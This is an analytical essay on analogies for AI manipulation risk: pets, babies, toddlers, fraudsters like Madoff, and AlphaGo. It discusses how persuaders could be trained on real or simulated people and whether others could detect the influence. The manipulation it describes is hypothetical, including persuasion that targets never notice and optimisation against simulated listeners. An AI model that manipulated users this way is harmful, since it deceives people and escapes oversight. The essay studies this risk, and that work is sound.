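Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, complains that people who write about the dangers of AI choose analogies for the impression they create. In one of his examples, Ajeya Cotra repeated on a podcast a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He doesn't object to analogies that merely explain an idea, but he thinks analogies are weak as arguments unless someone looks for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and sees how often the predicted result occurs.

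One reader replied that the retriever was the biased choice, since people have domesticated very few of the world's species. Barnett answered that researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees for their behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for good behaviour. Barnett has the better argument by Bartha's tests, because selection made retrievers gentle. But selection also made them lovable, so the analogy offers little reassurance about manipulation.

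Other readers doubted that anyone could reason without analogies about a system that doesn't exist. One pointed out that Barnett's own forecast, in which AIs will be "born directly into our society", makes them sound like children. Barnett said he meant that passage as a picture, not an argument. The most useful reply seems to be another reader's suggestion to ask whether an analogy makes a specific point. "AI will be to us as parents are to toddlers" is too vague to test, but "an influencer that predicts its target far better than the target predicts it will usually get its way" is a causal claim, and we can look for cases that contradict it.

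People plan much better than rats, but rats were hard to poison for a long time because a rat that feels ill after tasting a new food avoids it from then on. Around 1950, pest controllers began to use warfarin, which takes several days to work, so the rats didn't connect the bait with the illness. The cleverer side won by making the danger impossible to notice, but it needed a discovery in chemistry as well as cunning. Within about ten years, some rat populations had evolved resistance to warfarin, so in some places the advantage didn't last.

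### The four cases compared

| | Pets | Babies | Adults with toddlers | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who predicts and plans better | The target, by far | The target, by far | The influencer, by far | Neither, usually |
| Planning or selection | Selection, plus trial and error | Selection | Planning | Mostly planning |
| Time taken | Thousands of years of breeding, or months for a cat learning one owner's habits | Millions of years of evolution | Minutes | Hours to decades |
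| Shared interests | Large | Large but incomplete | Large with a parent, perhaps none with a stranger | Anything from shared to opposed |
| Chance to develop resistance | Long, but with little reason to use it | Long, and parents learn to discount some cries | Only by growing up | Good, through experience, law and rival messages |
| Noticed by the target | The influence, but rarely the method | Crying, but hardly the shape of the face | The offer, but often not the motive | The aim in a campaign, but not in a fraud |
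| Noticed by others | Yes, though researchers dispute the method | Yes | Usually, by other adults | Often, but sometimes too late |

Pets and babies show that it can take very little intelligence to influence people strongly, but they don't show that more intelligence would bring more influence. Chimpanzees solve many kinds of problems better than dogs do, yet hardly anyone wants one as a pet. People's preferences shape both dogs and chatbots, so the analogy with pets passes Bartha's tests as a warning about selection. That warning applies even to chatbots no more intelligent than today's.

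Of the four targets, only toddlers face an influencer who predicts and plans far better than they do. Joan Peskin's experiment gives some evidence that this gap matters, because most five-year-olds outwitted the puppet that kept taking three-year-olds' stickers. But toddlers lack the institutions that protect adults, and they can't take a course in resisting manipulation.

Adults can do something like that. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants played the part of a language model in training to learn how such models work. The exercise cut an AI's odds of then persuading them by 42%, so an AI that would otherwise have persuaded half of them would persuade about 37%. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). But participants seemed to respond differently to ethical requests and potentially malicious ones, which is more useful than resisting everything.

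People may not use such protection if they think only others need it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) cites research on the "third-person effect", people's tendency to believe that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

An adult with dementia may be a closer comparison than a toddler. She has known for most of her life what a swindler is, and her bank, her relatives and the courts can help her. People still cheat adults in her position, and it can take others a long time to find out. These protections work as well as they do because the people providing them don't have dementia, whereas a superintelligence would be far ahead of the people protecting us as well.

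Madoff persuaded people much more successfully than most election campaigns do, and differences in intelligence are unlikely to explain why. It matters more that he controlled the records, while campaigns face rivals. An AI with his advantages could do great harm without being superhuman, and even a superhuman AI might achieve less than its intelligence would suggest if it lacked them.

### Go, chess and moves that nobody foresaw

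In one other comparison, the influencer is far more capable than its targets, who are competent adults. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can predict the exact moves a modern chess program will use to beat a person, though everyone knows it will win. They argue that we can't predict exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do either, so our countermeasures might be useless.

The most famous unforeseen move came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move looked like a mistake to some commentators. The program estimated that a human would have about a one in 10,000 chance of playing it.

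Lee Sedol could see AlphaGo's stone on the board but didn't foresee what it would do, and at the end everyone knew who had won. A person who is manipulated, by contrast, may never learn that it happened. The Go comparison therefore supports the idea that a stronger system could find unfamiliar methods, but it provides little evidence about whether its targets would notice the results.

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A later program, AlphaZero, played 44 million practice games of chess in nine hours.

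This worked because the rules of these games never change and a computer can reproduce them exactly. The program could try a move, see where it led, go back and try another. Every game had a definite result, so the program could learn which moves worked, and a bad game wasted only a little electricity.

Go programs still had weaknesses after all that practice. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported training a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. So a player can be far stronger overall and still lose in a situation it hasn't learned to handle, although people needed a computer to find this weakness.

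### Practising on real people

Persuasion has no fixed rules, so a person can end the conversation, sleep on the decision or ring her brother. The car assistant quoted the SUV's price by the week, and it can't go back to find out what the same couple would have done with a monthly price.

It can, however, try the monthly price on somebody else. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has more of them in one day than AlphaZero had practice games of chess. Suppose the weekly price makes people like the SUV more than the monthly price does, by 0.05 standard deviations. By the formula used for comparing two groups, the company would need

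15.7 / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people for each version.

A large company could learn this from ordinary use, but it would also need a way to tell whether the attempt had worked. A company selling cars can count sales, but one trying to change people's views on immigration would have trouble telling, because few users say when they have changed their minds.

Some results also take time to measure, however fast the computer is. A program can finish a practice game of chess in moments, but it takes a year to find out whether a new belief lasts that long. Failed attempts are also risky, because the people involved may complain, and the company will have records of what its chatbot told them. Persuasion is most like Go when the result is quick and easy to count, such as a sale, a donation or a click.

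### Practising on simulated people

Experiments on real people take considerable time and money, as the economist Bickley points out. A persuader could avoid much of this time and expense by practising on language models that imitate people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects.

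That figure comes from the working paper, which covered 476 effects. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies came out, so the model couldn't have memorised all the results.

GPT-4 was predicting the average response of a large group. To tailor an argument, a persuader also needs to know how one particular person will respond. Researchers have tried to build "digital twins", models that imitate real people based on their earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins with an average accuracy of 71.7%. That is about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers, which implies a human figure of about 82%. But the twins reproduced only about half of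 the behavioural effects that researchers checked.

A twin can also score well without knowing anything about its person. Suppose that people's ratings of the SUV average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A "twin" that answered 50 for everybody would typically be wrong by about 16 points. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 studies, measures accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. By that measure the useless twin would be

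1 − 16 / 100 = 84% accurate.

The paper therefore also measures correlation, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A persuader choosing different arguments for different people would need a good correlation as well as high accuracy.

Simulated people also need to change their minds in the way real people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that the models changed their stated beliefs more often than people but in smaller steps. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing, which is what a persuader would want to learn from them. Their changes were statistically indistinguishable from people's only when the researchers gave them realistic starting opinions. Information about demographics and personality made no significant difference. *Do Simulated Users Push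 Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites another study, *Simulated customers never walk away*, which compared simulated customers with real purchases.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to train persuaders on simulated listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model practised on another model and became better at persuading both that model and others it hadn't practised on, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models. The method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also estimates, after every turn, how far the persuader has moved the simulated listener. This gives the persuader a running measure of its progress, which real conversations lack. The skill it learned also carried over to unfamiliar models. But both papers tested persuasion on models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

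An inaccurate simulation could still be useful. Suppose a persuader writes 1,000 versions of a message and uses the one that works best on simulated people. If the versions' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the average version. When simulated and real persuasiveness have a correlation of r, the expected gain with real people is

gain = r × 3.24 standard deviations.

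With a correlation of only 0.3, the persuader gains about 1 standard deviation, roughly what they would gain by writing four versions and knowing for certain which was best.

This calculation assumes that the simulation's errors are unrelated to how the persuader writes its messages. A system that trains against a simulation may learn to exploit the simulation's errors and produce messages that work only on simulated people. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its simulation of chess was exact.

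At present, the Go comparison shows what a system can do when it can practice in an exact simulation, which doesn't exist for persuasion. But simulated conversations may improve, and a company can correct them with data from real ones. The comparison could then become stronger, even without a large increase in general intelligence.

Chess is also relevant to whether people could use AI to defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we should compare AI with people who have AI help, not with people alone. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, uses the history of chess to suggest that their argument may weaken over time. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Today the human partner adds very little. Someone who used an AI adviser to resist an AI persuader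 might likewise depend almost entirely on the adviser, and would need it to be capable and honest.

### Which premises the analogies support

The argument about superintelligence needs all four of its premises, and each analogy bears on only some of them.

| Analogy | Better prediction of people | Openness to unrecognised influence | Motive or selection | No detection by others in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
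| Pets | Untouched | Some support | Strong support for selection | Untouched |
| Babies | Untouched | Some support | Support for selection | Untouched |
| Adults with toddlers | Support | Support, but only for small children | Untouched | Some evidence against |
| Human persuaders | Untouched | Support | Support for human motives | Mixed |
| Go and chess | Support within games | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

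Several analogies that support the same premise can strengthen one another, but they don't make up for a lack of support for another premise. If each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. They probably aren't independent, because a system that can predict its users may also be able to predict investigators, which would raise the combined chance.

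The premise about detection has the least support. Madoff's fraud is the best evidence for it among these cases, and even there Markopolos saw what was happening. But the cases in which outsiders detected an influence offer limited reassurance, because none of the investigators faced an influencer far more capable than themselves. Biologists are more intelligent than the dogs they study, and Markopolos understood options at least as well as Madoff did. Detecting influence by comparison with a control group depends less on the investigator matching the influencer's ability.
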